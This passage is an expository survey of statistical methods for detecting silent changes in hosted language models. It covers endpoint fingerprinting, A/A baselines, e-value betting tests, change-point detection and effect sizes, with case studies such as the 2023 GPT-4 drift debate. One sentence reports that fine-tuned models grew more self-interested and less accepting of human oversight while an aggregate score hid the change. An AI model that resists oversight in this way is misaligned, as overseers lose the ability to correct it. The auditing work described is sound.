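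The same system had monitored several hosts of the model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct the month before. Nearly every check of DeepInfra raised an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, raised none. Leshin and colleagues do not explain DeepInfra's result. Successive checks may have reached different configurations, in which case the service was constantly varying rather than changing from one stable state to another.

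Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, looked for such variation at OpenAI. Some of the company's models return each answer with a "system fingerprint", a label that is supposed to identify the configuration behind the request. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, the researchers collected 69,600 of these labels for six model names, using the same prompt, account and seed and a temperature of 0 each time. Each name returned 37 to 223 different labels, and its most common label appeared on only 7.2% to 18.8% of its answers. The labels also varied for names that include a release date, which customers use to keep a model fixed. GPT-4o's snapshot of May 13, 2024 had the fewest labels, 37.

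The labels show that a model's configuration can change while its name stays the same. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that so much variation in configuration would defeat tests that treat the output distribution as a stand-in for the model, but their data do not establish this because they compared labels, not answers. OpenAI has never documented exactly what the label covers, and many of the configurations may produce practically the same text. Moonshot's endpoint shows that a hosted model can look stable in a test on outputs, whatever is happening on the servers.

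Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, sent 12 prompts 50 times to seven endpoints serving DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each prompt asked for a choice among a few digits. They compared how often each answer appeared with the probabilities reported by DeepSeek's own endpoint. Their score estimates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and subtracts the amount expected by chance, so a service that matches DeepSeek's endpoint should score about zero.

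DeepSeek's endpoint scored −0.0007 against itself (p = 0.515). The six other hosts scored between 0.12 and 0.57, and the test rejected all of them. To see how much the score varied at one host, the researchers collected four more batches from DigitalOcean, which had scored 0.125. The new scores ranged from 0.121 to 0.148. This variation was much smaller than DigitalOcean's distance from DeepSeek, so changing conditions at that host are unlikely to explain the rejection.

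The p-values are less certain than they look. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that caching, batching or routing can make repeated answers more alike than independent draws. Their records also do not show whether they alternated requests between hosts, so some of the differences could reflect when they queried each host. The rejections apply only to these 12 prompts and do not identify a cause. Aliyun, the host with the highest score, completed 45 of 89 programming and computer tasks, compared with 48 for DeepSeek's endpoint.

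The researchers also looked for occasional deviations. They had each host generate 20 sequences of 500 tokens and measured how much more or less surprising the tokens were than DeepSeek's probabilities predicted. StreamLake had the smallest typical deviation of all seven endpoints but the second-largest maximum. It may usually serve a close match and sometimes something else, although 20 sequences are too few to be sure.

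### Measuring the background variation

Variation between sessions causes false alarms that a larger sample can't prevent. Suppose a model refuses 10% of prompts on average, but the rate drifts from session to session with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 2 percentage points because of server conditions. If the auditor collects $n$ answers in one session and $n$ in another, the difference between the two refusal rates has a variance of about

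$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}+2\tau^2$$

where $p$ is the average refusal rate. The usual test includes only the first term. The table shows how often it would report a change at the 5% threshold if the service had only its normal variation.

| Answers in each session | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 77% |

With enough answers, the test can detect the difference between a busy hour and a quiet one. Shuffling the labels within each prompt does not correct for this, because answers from different sessions are not interchangeable.

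An auditor can estimate how different an unchanged model may look by running an A/A comparison, which applies the whole procedure to two samples from the same unchanged model. Samples collected within a few minutes of each other will probably meet similar server conditions and differ by little more than chance, so the auditor should spread them over different hours and days, with gaps like those in the real comparison. The auditor can then set the threshold for reporting a change above the differences found in these A/A comparisons. If 19 independent A/A comparisons are run under similar conditions, another comparison of the unchanged service has a one in twenty chance of showing a larger difference than all of them.

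One A/A comparison is not enough to show that a rule has no false alarms. Xu and colleagues tried to repair their count of newly solved problems by requiring two successes instead of one, which removed all seven false gains. But when they applied the new rule to 110 comparisons between 11 evaluations of the untrained model, it still counted an average of 5.8% of the unsolved problems as gains, and 13.6% in the worst comparison. These comparisons required no new evaluations, but because they reuse the same 11, they contain less information than 110 separate comparisons would.

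Auditors can do something similar by collecting the reference sample in several sessions and comparing the sessions with one another. This also makes the later test more sensitive. In the refusal example, if 1,000 answers are collected from each version in one session, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 percentage points. Spreading the same number of answers over ten sessions of 100 reduces it to 1.6 points.

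When the provider still serves both versions, the auditor should mix queries to the two in random order, so that both samples cover the same times of day. The two versions may still run on different hardware, which mixing the queries cannot correct. After a silent change, the old version is no longer available, so the auditor can only match the hours and weekdays of the reference sample.

The settings must stay fixed too, including the temperature, the limit on answer length, the account and the server region, and it is worth checking that they take effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that setting the temperature for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 produces no error message but has no effect. An auditor who believed the temperature was 0 could mistake ordinary sampling variation for a change in the model.

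Lowering the temperature to reduce noise can backfire. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. Lowering the temperature also changes the behavior under study, so auditors should use the same temperature as the model's users.

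A threshold based on background variation hides any real change smaller than that variation. If some of the A/A sessions reached a faulty server, the fault will also be counted as normal variation. Such a threshold might have stopped the constant alarms at a host like DeepInfra in November 2025, but customers would still have received answers that varied between checks. The auditor should therefore report the size of the background variation along with the test result.

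## How can a model be monitored for months without repeated false alarms?

A threshold that is safe for one comparison does not stay safe when an auditor repeats the comparison every hour or every day. If the model never changes, 24 independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm with probability

$$1-0.95^{24}\approx 0.71$$

An auditor who tests hourly will therefore raise a false alarm on most days, and one who tests daily should expect about 18 a year.

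A Bonferroni correction controls false alarms if the auditor knows in advance how many tests they will run. For a year of daily tests, it lowers the p-value threshold to 0.05/365, or about 0.00014. A permutation test needs about 7,300 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. The correction also treats each day separately, so a slight change that gives a p-value of 0.03 every day for a month never triggers an alarm.

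The auditor could instead add each day's answers to a growing sample and retest the whole sample. This lets weak evidence build up but causes more false alarms. With a standard test at the 5% level, testing ten times as the sample steadily grows produces a false alarm about 19% of the time. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024), someone who keeps checking this way is typically certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

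### Testing by betting

Testing by betting lets the auditor look at the evidence after every batch of answers. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis that the model has not changed. Each batch multiplies the wealth by an e-value, a payoff that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The auditor can't expect to profit if the model has not changed, so a large wealth is evidence of a change.

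Suppose a model has always refused 10% of the prompts in a set, and the auditor bets that the rate has risen to 18%. Each refusal multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.18/0.10 = 1.8, and every other answer multiplies it by 0.82/0.90 ≈ 0.91. If the rate is still 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.10 × 1.8 + 0.90 × (0.82/0.90) = 1, so the bet is fair.

The auditor reports a change when the wealth reaches 20. Let $\pi$ be the probability that this ever happens with an unchanged model. If the auditor stops betting at that moment, their expected wealth is at least $20\pi$. Fair bets cannot raise the expected wealth above 1, whatever rule the auditor uses for stopping, so $\pi$ is at most 1/20. The general result is Ville's inequality:

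$$P\left(W_t\ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } t\right)\le\alpha$$

where $W_t$ is the wealth after $t$ batches. With a threshold of 20, the 5% limit covers the monitor's whole lifetime, however often the auditor checks.

If a real change multiplies the wealth by 1.3 per batch, the wealth is 17.9 after 11 batches and 23.3 after 12, so it passes the alarm threshold of 20 at batch 12. In the refusal example, a true refusal rate of 18% raises the logarithm of the wealth by an average of 0.0295 per answer, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 100 answers. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one. Ramdas and Wang prove that no other betting strategy makes the wealth grow faster in the long run.

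Frequent checking can even reduce the number of answers needed. Ramdas and Wang consider a coin that lands heads either 50% or 60% of the time, with a 5% chance of error allowed in each direction. The best test with a fixed number of tosses needs 280. A betting test that stops when the wealth reaches 20 or falls to 0.05 needs fewer than 140 on average.

### A learned bet on behavior scores

The refusal bet required a guess about what had changed. Richter and colleagues train a small neural network to choose the bets instead. Their test sends each prompt to both versions and gives each answer a behavior score between 0 and 1. If the old version's answer scores $b$ and the new version's scores $b'$, the payoff is

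$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

where $\phi$ is the network and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance, which is zero if no change is acceptable. The network's output always stays strictly between −1/2 and 1/2, so the payoff is positive.

After each batch, the researchers retrain the network on all the scores so far to maximize the average logarithm of the payoff, then use the retrained network only on the next batch. This order keeps the bet fair. If the two score distributions are identical, $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(b')$ have the same expected value, so the expected payoff is 1 whatever the network has learned. A badly trained network slows detection but does not raise the false-alarm rate.

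Richter and colleagues tried the test on three small chat models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each one on unsafe answers to remove its safety training and saved ten copies along the way. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection for provoking toxic text, and the behavior score came from Perspective API, which estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic. They ran the test 48 times on each copy, with up to 2,000 prompts per run. For Llama, the detection rate was almost 80% even for the copies closest to the original, and the test needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. The results for Gemma and Mistral were similar.

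To measure false alarms, they compared each of the three original models with itself, using 4,000 prompts and 24 runs. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three. In the same test on the ten altered Llama copies, nine raised no false alarms and one raised them in 2 of 24 runs (8%). So few runs are weak evidence on their own, since a test with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would still raise none in 24 runs about 8% of the time. The main reason to trust the 5% limit is Ville's inequality.

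After every batch of 25 prompts, up to 160 times per run, the researchers also ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on all the scores collected so far. It raised a false alarm in 2 of 24 runs for Llama and 2 of 24 for Gemma, while the betting test raised one for Llama and none for Gemma. This difference could easily be chance. Repeated testing should have caused far more false alarms, but both samples came from the same prompts, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. This probably kept the false alarm rate of each Kolmogorov-Smirnov test below the nominal 5%.

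### Tolerating small shifts

Richter and colleagues define the distance between the two score distributions as the largest average difference $\phi(b)-\phi(b')$ that any permitted network can achieve. If this distance is at most the tolerance $\epsilon$, the expected payoff is at most $(1+\epsilon)/e^{\epsilon}$, which never exceeds 1, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

Dividing by $e^{\epsilon}$ reduces the wealth on every bet. With a tolerance of 0.0038, the reduction is about 0.4% per prompt, or 32% over a batch of 100. The wealth grows only if the gains from the difference between the versions exceed this reduction.

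The researchers got the value 0.0038 by comparing Llama 3 under its usual settings with the same model at a higher temperature and with other sampling changes. They then fine-tuned the model on five groups of tasks unrelated to producing toxic text. All five resulting models became more toxic, and at low tolerances the test detected all five in every run of 4,000 prompts. The model trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

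The test detected changes less often as the tolerance rose toward each model's estimated distance from the original. For one model, it still reported a change in 3 of 24 runs at two tolerances above that distance, where it should rarely have done so. This could be chance, but the distance may also have been underestimated. For heavily altered models, the estimate kept rising as the network received more training data, up to the full collection of prompts. The meaning of a tolerance therefore depends on the network and the amount of data, so an auditor should estimate the tolerance with the same network and sample size as the test.

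In the translation experiment, Richter and colleagues scored outputs with BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation. They imagined a developer who would accept any change no larger than the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, the examples raised the average score from 0.168 to 0.177, which gave a tolerance of 0.0072. The multilingual model Aya-23-8B scored 0.297, and the test detected the difference in nearly all 32 runs after 100 prompts.

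For larger models, the same rule gave a tolerance of 0.0604, more than eight times as high, because worked examples raised the score of Llama 3 70B from 0.079 to 0.121. Aya's larger version scored 0.123, and none of ten runs with up to 600 prompts reported a change. The tolerance allowed this 55% rise because a different prompt could have had a similar effect. A developer who cares about translation quality might have wanted to know about the improvement, so they should check what a tolerance permits before relying on it.

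The test needs fresh answers from both versions at every step. A developer who has kept the old model can generate them, but an outside auditor watching for a silent change has only a stored sample of the old version's answers. Each stored answer can be used in only one bet, so 4,000 answers would last for 40 batches of 100.

### Reusing one baseline

Stability Monitor, the system of Leshin and colleagues, takes a new fingerprint every few hours and compares it with the same baseline fingerprint by energy distance. It uses methods based on e-values to combine the resulting p-values into cumulative evidence. When the evidence passes a threshold, the system reports a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

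In the controlled trials, each change triggered exactly one alarm. Detecting the small drop in temperature took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests. This took less than a day with the trials' hourly fingerprints, but would take three days with one every four hours. Parasail confirmed the cause of one live alarm. However, Leshin and colleagues give no measured false-alarm rate, so the reliability of the alarms depends on how the system combines its p-values.

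*E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) describes how to convert p-values into e-values and when e-values can be combined. Any decreasing function of the p-value can serve as an e-value if the area under its curve between 0 and 1 is at most 1. For example, $1/(2\sqrt{p})$ turns a p-value of 0.01 into 5, 0.05 into 2.2 and 0.5 into 0.7. The auditor may multiply e-values if each has an expected value of at most 1 given all the earlier ones, and may average them no matter how strongly they depend on one another.

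Comparisons with a shared baseline do not meet the condition for multiplying. If the baseline happens to be unusual, every later fingerprint will look different from it, and the auditor will count the same accident as new evidence each time. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) identifies this as the problem of comparing many samples with a single control, which the statistician Charles Dunnett studied in 1955.

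Comparing many new observations with the same large reference set can greatly increase the false-alarm rate of Fisher's method, as *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows. With three times as many new observations as reference observations, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%. The rate approaches 50% as more new observations arrive.

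A simple model of a monitor has the same problem. Suppose each fingerprint yields one normally distributed number, and the auditor converts each p-value to $1/(2\sqrt{p})$ and multiplies the results to get a running product, called the wealth. If the baseline lies more than about 1.4 standard deviations from its expected value, the wealth tends to grow without limit, and a false alarm is eventually certain. About 16% of baselines are that far off, so the lifetime false-alarm rate is more than three times the intended 5%.

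Leshin and colleagues do not specify how they combine p-values, so it is unclear whether Stability Monitor has this flaw. They also do not count the observed division as one of the shuffles, so a p-value can be zero. The best functions for converting p-values to e-values turn zero into an infinite e-value. With 1,000 shuffles, an unchanged model would produce a p-value of zero about once in 1,000 fingerprints, or roughly twice a year at one fingerprint every four hours.

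The auditor might fix the shared-baseline problem by comparing each new fingerprint with all the earlier ones pooled together. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that p-values are independent when each new observation is compared with all previous data. The same reasoning applies to whole fingerprints if the comparison ignores the order of the earlier ones, and the auditor may then multiply the evidence from successive comparisons. After an undetected change, however, the altered fingerprints join the pool and make later ones look less unusual.

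Averaging the e-values also works, but it detects changes much more slowly. An auditor who plans 100 comparisons can give each e-value a weight of 1/100 and report a change when the weighted total reaches 20, so the e-values must add up to 2,000. If a change produces an e-value of 5 at every fingerprint, their product reaches 25 after two fingerprints, while the weighted total reaches only 5 after all 100.

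Neither repair prevents alarms caused by server load or routing, because the distributions then differ and the wealth should grow. An auditor who doesn't want these alarms can set the tolerance above the variation found in A/A comparisons.

### Trading delay for fewer false alarms

A single bet that runs for months loses wealth while the model stays the same. In the refusal example, 1,000 answers from an unchanged model typically reduce the wealth to about one seventy-billionth. If the refusal rate then rises to 18%, the auditor needs about 950 more answers to bring the wealth up to 20, compared with 100 if the change had come at the start.

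Change-point detection, the branch of statistics concerned with finding when a stream of data starts to behave differently, avoids this by opening a new bet at every step. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, build on two classical ways of combining the bets:

$$\text{CUSUM: } M_n=L_n\cdot\max(M_{n-1},1)\qquad \text{Shiryaev–Roberts: } M_n=L_n\cdot(M_{n-1}+1)$$

$L_n$ is the payoff of batch $n$. CUSUM keeps only the most successful bet, and Shiryaev–Roberts adds all the bets together. With either rule, earlier losses do not reduce the value of a bet that the auditor opened just before the change.

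This method gives up the lifetime guarantee. The auditor puts in new money at every step, so even an unchanged model will usually trigger an alarm eventually. The auditor can still control the average run length, which is the average number of batches before a false alarm. With an alarm threshold of $A$, it is at least $A$. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) also shows that the probability of a false alarm within the first $m$ batches is at most $m/A$. The delay after a real change is about $\ln A$ divided by the average growth of the log wealth per batch.

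The table assumes one batch a day and a change that multiplies the wealth by 1.3 per batch.

| Threshold | Average time to a false alarm | Chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days | Delay after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | at least 100 days | at most 30% | 18 days |
| 1,000 | at least 2.7 years | at most 3% | 27 days |
| 10,000 | at least 27 years | at most 0.3% | 36 days |

Multiplying the threshold by ten makes false alarms about ten times rarer and adds only nine days to the delay, so an auditor willing to wait a few weeks can have very few false alarms. Even 18 days is too long for faults like the ones that degraded Claude in 2025, some of which lasted only days. Sending more prompts per day shortens the delay because each batch then provides more evidence.

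An auditor can limit the chance of any false alarm over the whole period to 5% by accepting a slightly longer delay. For 1,000 days of monitoring, they can divide the initial wealth of 1 into 1,000 equal parts and stake one part each day. The total still starts at 1, so Ville's inequality applies, but a bet opened on the day of the change has to grow 20,000-fold to raise an alarm by itself. If it grows by a factor of 1.3 with each daily batch, this takes 38 days. Saha and Ramdas use stakes that shrink over time, which allows monitoring without an end date. The delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

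Shin and colleagues tested their method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball scores from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no game ended with a margin above 80 points, and looked for a rise in the average margin from −1 or less to more than 1. They set the average run length before a false alarm to at least 1,000 games, which is more than ten seasons. The method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. Behavior scores also have fixed limits, so an auditor could monitor them the same way without knowing their distribution.

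The auditor still has to choose a bet without knowing what will change. They can divide the stake among several bets, for example on more refusals, fewer refusals or longer answers. If they split it equally among ten bets, the right one starts with a tenth of the stake. If that bet grows by a factor of 1.3 per batch, the smaller start delays detection by at most nine batches. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) combines a family of bets this way, but finds that mixing them does not by itself make detection faster.

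Monitoring many services also requires a higher threshold. If each of the 189 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tracked had a 5% lifetime chance of a false alarm, an auditor would expect about nine false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all the endpoints at 5%, the auditor would have to raise the threshold from 20 to 3,780. In the example with growth by a factor of 1.3 per batch from the start, the alarm would then come at batch 32 instead of batch 12.

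These calculations suit an auditor who sends a fixed set of prompts. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) considers companies that monitor real conversations. There, the users and their questions also change, and each answer influences the next prompt. An alarm may then occur only because people have started asking about something else, and a test that assumes independent answers may give too many alarms.

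Xie recommends linking alarms to actions such as an audit, a human review or a temporary switch to another system, and rebuilding the reference afterwards. Stability Monitor changes its baseline automatically after an alarm, which suits a customer who wants to hear about the next change. But if the alarm came during a temporary fault, the new baseline will contain the fault, and the repair will trigger a second alarm. A regulator should also keep the original reference sample, because a model can pass every comparison with its latest baseline and still be far from the version the regulator certified.

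## If a change is already known, how can its size be measured?

A p-value is a poor measure of the size of a known change, because it also depends on the number of answers. Suppose one update raises refusals from 10% to 11%, and the auditor has 20,000 answers from each version. The p-value is about 0.001. Another update raises refusals from 10% to 30%, but the auditor has only 30 answers from each version. The p-value is about 0.05, so ranking the updates by p-value would put the smaller change first.

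An effect size estimates how much the two versions differ. Sampling more answers makes the estimate more precise but not systematically larger. The effect size can be a general distance between the two output distributions or the difference in how often the versions show a specific behavior.

### Distances between output distributions

The estimated MMD can serve as a distance between any two models. Gao and colleagues used it to compare 13 models with one another, collecting 100 answers to each of 25 Wikipedia prompts. Models from the same family, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, were usually close, but a preview version of GPT-4 was not close to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

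These comparisons help interpret the MMD, because its scale depends on the kernel, the prompts and the length of the answers. In the audit of Llama endpoints, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from the full-precision weights. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also 0.03 from Llama-3 8B, and OLMo 7B was 0.04 away, so the text from Perplexity's endpoint differed from the original model's about as much as a different model's would.

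A large distance does not necessarily mean a large difference in quality. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints or model variants with the difference in their accuracy on coding problems. The MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy differences (R² = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart even though both were less than 10% accurate. For Llama-3.1 8B, Perplexity's endpoint wrote incorrect code, while the 4-bit version produced nonsense.

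Accuracy can also hide changes that a distance reveals. Take a kernel that gives two answers a similarity of 1 if both are correct answers to the same prompt, and 0 otherwise. The MMD is then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[(p_x-q_x)^2\right]$$

where $p_x$ and $q_x$ are the old and new versions' chances of answering prompt $x$ correctly. If the new version is 10 percentage points better on half the prompts and 10 points worse on the rest, its overall accuracy is unchanged, but the MMD is 0.01.

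In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) measured how much models changed between successive releases. They gave 32 models from six families the same 10,000 prompts and converted each answer to an embedding. For each pair of models, they then averaged the distance between the two answers to each prompt. The change from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 Turbo was by far the largest. Changes between releases from 2024 to 2026 were smaller and roughly similar across families. An MMD computed from the embeddings of individual tokens ranked the pairs of models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

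Their average corresponds to only the first part of the energy distance, which also subtracts the variation within each version. Without that subtraction, an unchanged model that words its answers differently each time gets a distance above zero. Any measure that cannot be negative has the same problem, including the one Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar use in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They report the distance as the effect size and obtain a p-value from a permutation test. A/A comparisons can show how much of such a distance is background variation.

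### The difference in a rate

A customer cannot tell from a distance what has changed. The difference in the rate of a named behavior is easier to interpret. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 100 sensitive questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly. The March version answered 21 and the June version five, a drop of 16 percentage points. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is

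$$\sqrt{\frac{0.21\times0.79}{100}+\frac{0.05\times0.95}{100}}\approx 0.046$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from about 7 to 25 points. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. A customer who tolerates changes of up to 5 points could conclude that this change is too large, while one who tolerates up to 10 points would need more data.

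Both versions received the same questions, so an auditor with the individual answers can do better. If $b$ of the $n$ questions changed in one direction and $c$ in the other, the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If the June version answered only questions that the March version had also answered, then $b=16$ and $c=0$. The standard error falls to 3.7 points and the interval narrows to about 9 to 23 points.

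### The ChatGPT drift study and its critics

Chen and colleagues compared dated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI offered side by side, so they knew in advance that the models differed. The first version of their paper, from July 2023, covered prime numbers, sensitive questions, programming and visual puzzles. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem...*, reported its most striking result, a fall in accuracy on prime numbers from 98% to 2%. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran and passed their tests also fell, from 52% to 10%. The paper seemed to confirm many users' suspicion that GPT-4 had become worse.

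Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that these results did not show a loss of ability. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In most cases neither version did the calculation. One March answer listed the possible divisors and then, without trying any, declared that none of them worked. GPT-4's usual guess had changed between versions, and a test containing only primes made this look like a collapse in mathematical ability.

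They also objected to the programming test. The June version put triple quotation marks around its code, a common way to format code in a chat window. Chen and colleagues had submitted each answer unedited to the programming site LeetCode, which rejected code with these marks.

The revised paper added 500 composite numbers to the test. With these included, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A program that called every number composite would score about the same as the June version. The March version cannot have called nearly every number prime, since that would also have given a score of about 50%. If it still recognized 98% of the primes, it must have identified about 70% of the composites.

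The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March version could apparently recognize many composites with small factors, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that all the versions were equally bad holds only for the harder numbers.

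Another task in the revised paper, counting "happy" numbers, supports its broader point about habits. A number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits leads to 1. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% between versions. Without that request, it rose from 27.0% to 32.0%. The June version often didn't reason step by step when asked, which could explain the drop even if it could still do the arithmetic.

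For the programming test, the researchers now also removed the text around the code before submitting it. With that text removed, the success rate rose from 52% to 70% between versions. With only 50 problems, treating the samples as independent gives a 95% interval from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 37, so the improvement may be due to chance. The interval for the original drop runs from 26 to 58 points. Chen and colleagues still considered the extra marks a problem, because the prompt had asked for code only. In 2026, Chishti and colleagues cited the fall to 10% without mentioning the corrected result.

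### What a behavioral measure measures

Both programming results are correct, but they measure different things. The first is the share of answers that run without editing, which matters to a company whose software executes them automatically. The second is the share that contain a working program, which matters more to a person copying code from a chat window. Calling either one "coding ability" can lead readers to confuse the two, as many did in 2023.

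Formatting can also make an update look better than it is. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 in an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer complex questions. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% with the March version to 37.8% with the June version. In one example, the March version found the right answer but did not write it in the format the agent required, so the agent returned an error.

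Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a model can do given a suitable prompt, from behavior, what it does with a particular prompt. A drop in a score is direct evidence only of changed behavior. To argue that the model has lost an ability, an auditor has to show that the drop persists with other prompts and scoring rules. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that customers can be harmed even if the model has lost no ability, because prompts and software that worked with the old version can stop working.

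In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor asked whether such results reflect the model or the prompt. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), which compares 44 models, found that changing one word can alter a result considerably. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore words most questions in six ways. Its confidence intervals treat each question, not each wording, as an independent observation.

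Kaplan also calibrates the measure, first with an A/A comparison and then with models fine-tuned on medical advice, with a rising share of harmful advice, to see how it responds to known changes. The measure could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. In a preliminary run, however, the overall score for seven kinds of behavior did not change, even though the models had become more self-interested and less willing to accept human oversight.

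The measured size of a change can also depend on the model's settings during testing. Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, which is the default, its answers looked no worse than those of a copy trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

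### Gains and losses that cancel out

An overall score can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.8 points between March and June 2023, but 27.9% of its answers changed. For customers who depend on particular answers, the negative flip rate may be more useful than the overall score. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines it as the share of questions the old version answered correctly that the new one gets wrong.

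This rate also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether documents are relevant to a search. Switching from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 caused 4.8% of judgments to regress with one prompt and 11.5% with another.

Randomness alone can also produce negative flips. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer to each question and both samples come from the same model, the expected rate is about

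$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions. Suppose a model always answers half the questions correctly and has a 50% chance on each of the others. It will appear to lose about 17% of its correct answers when the auditor simply runs the test again.

Repeating each question helps separate such noise from real change. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, had small versions of Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 answer 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points. By the study's criterion, 306 questions improved and 254 got worse, so the overall gain was the net result of much larger changes that mostly canceled out. Qwen 3 did better than Qwen 2.5 in physics, economics and psychology but worse in law.

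The criterion is too lenient for some questions. It counts a shift of two answers in ten as reliable, but an unchanged model with a 50% chance of answering correctly would show a shift at least that large about half the time. Still, the median shift among the questions counted as changed was nine answers in ten, far more than chance would produce.

Losses may also be concentrated in particular kinds of input. *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel et al., 2024) presents a method for finding "slices", groups of similar inputs on which performance changed. The method converts the inputs to embeddings, groups them by content and by the two versions' errors, and chooses a short description for each group from phrases written by a language model. A person then checks each description against examples.

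They applied the method to updates of three image-tagging services and three language models. In the image services, they found 63 cases in which accuracy on a slice fell significantly. Google's service improved overall, but its accuracy at detecting stop signs fell by more than 60 points. Its accuracy at tagging people in black-and-white photographs fell by 17.7 points, which would matter to a newspaper with an old photo archive.

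The evidence for language models was weaker. An update to GPT-3 improved its answers to 21.2% of questions and worsened its answers to 14%, but none of the three language models had a statistically significant loss on any slice. The basketball slice, where GPT-3's score fell most, contained only 57 questions. Even for the image services, with over 1.5 million test cases, the slices explained 5% to 17% of the variation in how performance changed across inputs.

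## How can a language model describe the difference in words?

An auditor can measure the rate of a behavior only after naming it, and a new release may differ in ways that nobody thought to count. A language model can read hundreds of answers from both versions and suggest how they differ. Each suggestion is a hypothesis, a sentence such as "version B uses more tables than version A" that the auditor can check on new answers. This check is essential because a language model asked to list differences will usually list some, even if both samples come from the same version.

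### Propose and verify

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) divides the work between two models. A proposer reads a few texts from each of two sets and completes a sentence about how the sets differ. A verifier checks each completed sentence, or hypothesis, against many more texts. The proposer, GPT-3, could read only about 2,000 tokens at once, which left room for five texts from each set. The researchers repeated the request with different texts until they had 60 hypotheses, often favoring texts that a trained classifier could most easily assign to one set.

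For each hypothesis, the verifier saw one text from each side and had to answer whether the first was, for example, "more positive" than the second. It then answered again with the texts in reverse order. The score for a pair is

$$\hat h(x_1,x_0)=\tfrac12\bigl(V(x_1,x_0)-V(x_0,x_1)+1\bigr)$$

where $x_1$ is the new text, $x_0$ is the old one, and $V$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A pair scores 1 if the verifier picks the new text both times, 0 if it picks the old text both times, and 1/2 if it gives the same answer in both orders. The average over 400 random pairs estimates how well the hypothesis separates the two sides, and the system returns the five hypotheses with the highest averages. If 20% of the new answers contain a table and none of the old ones do, "contains a table" should score 0.6. A classifier that looked only for tables would have the same accuracy, so a good hypothesis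 is in effect a classifier that people can read.

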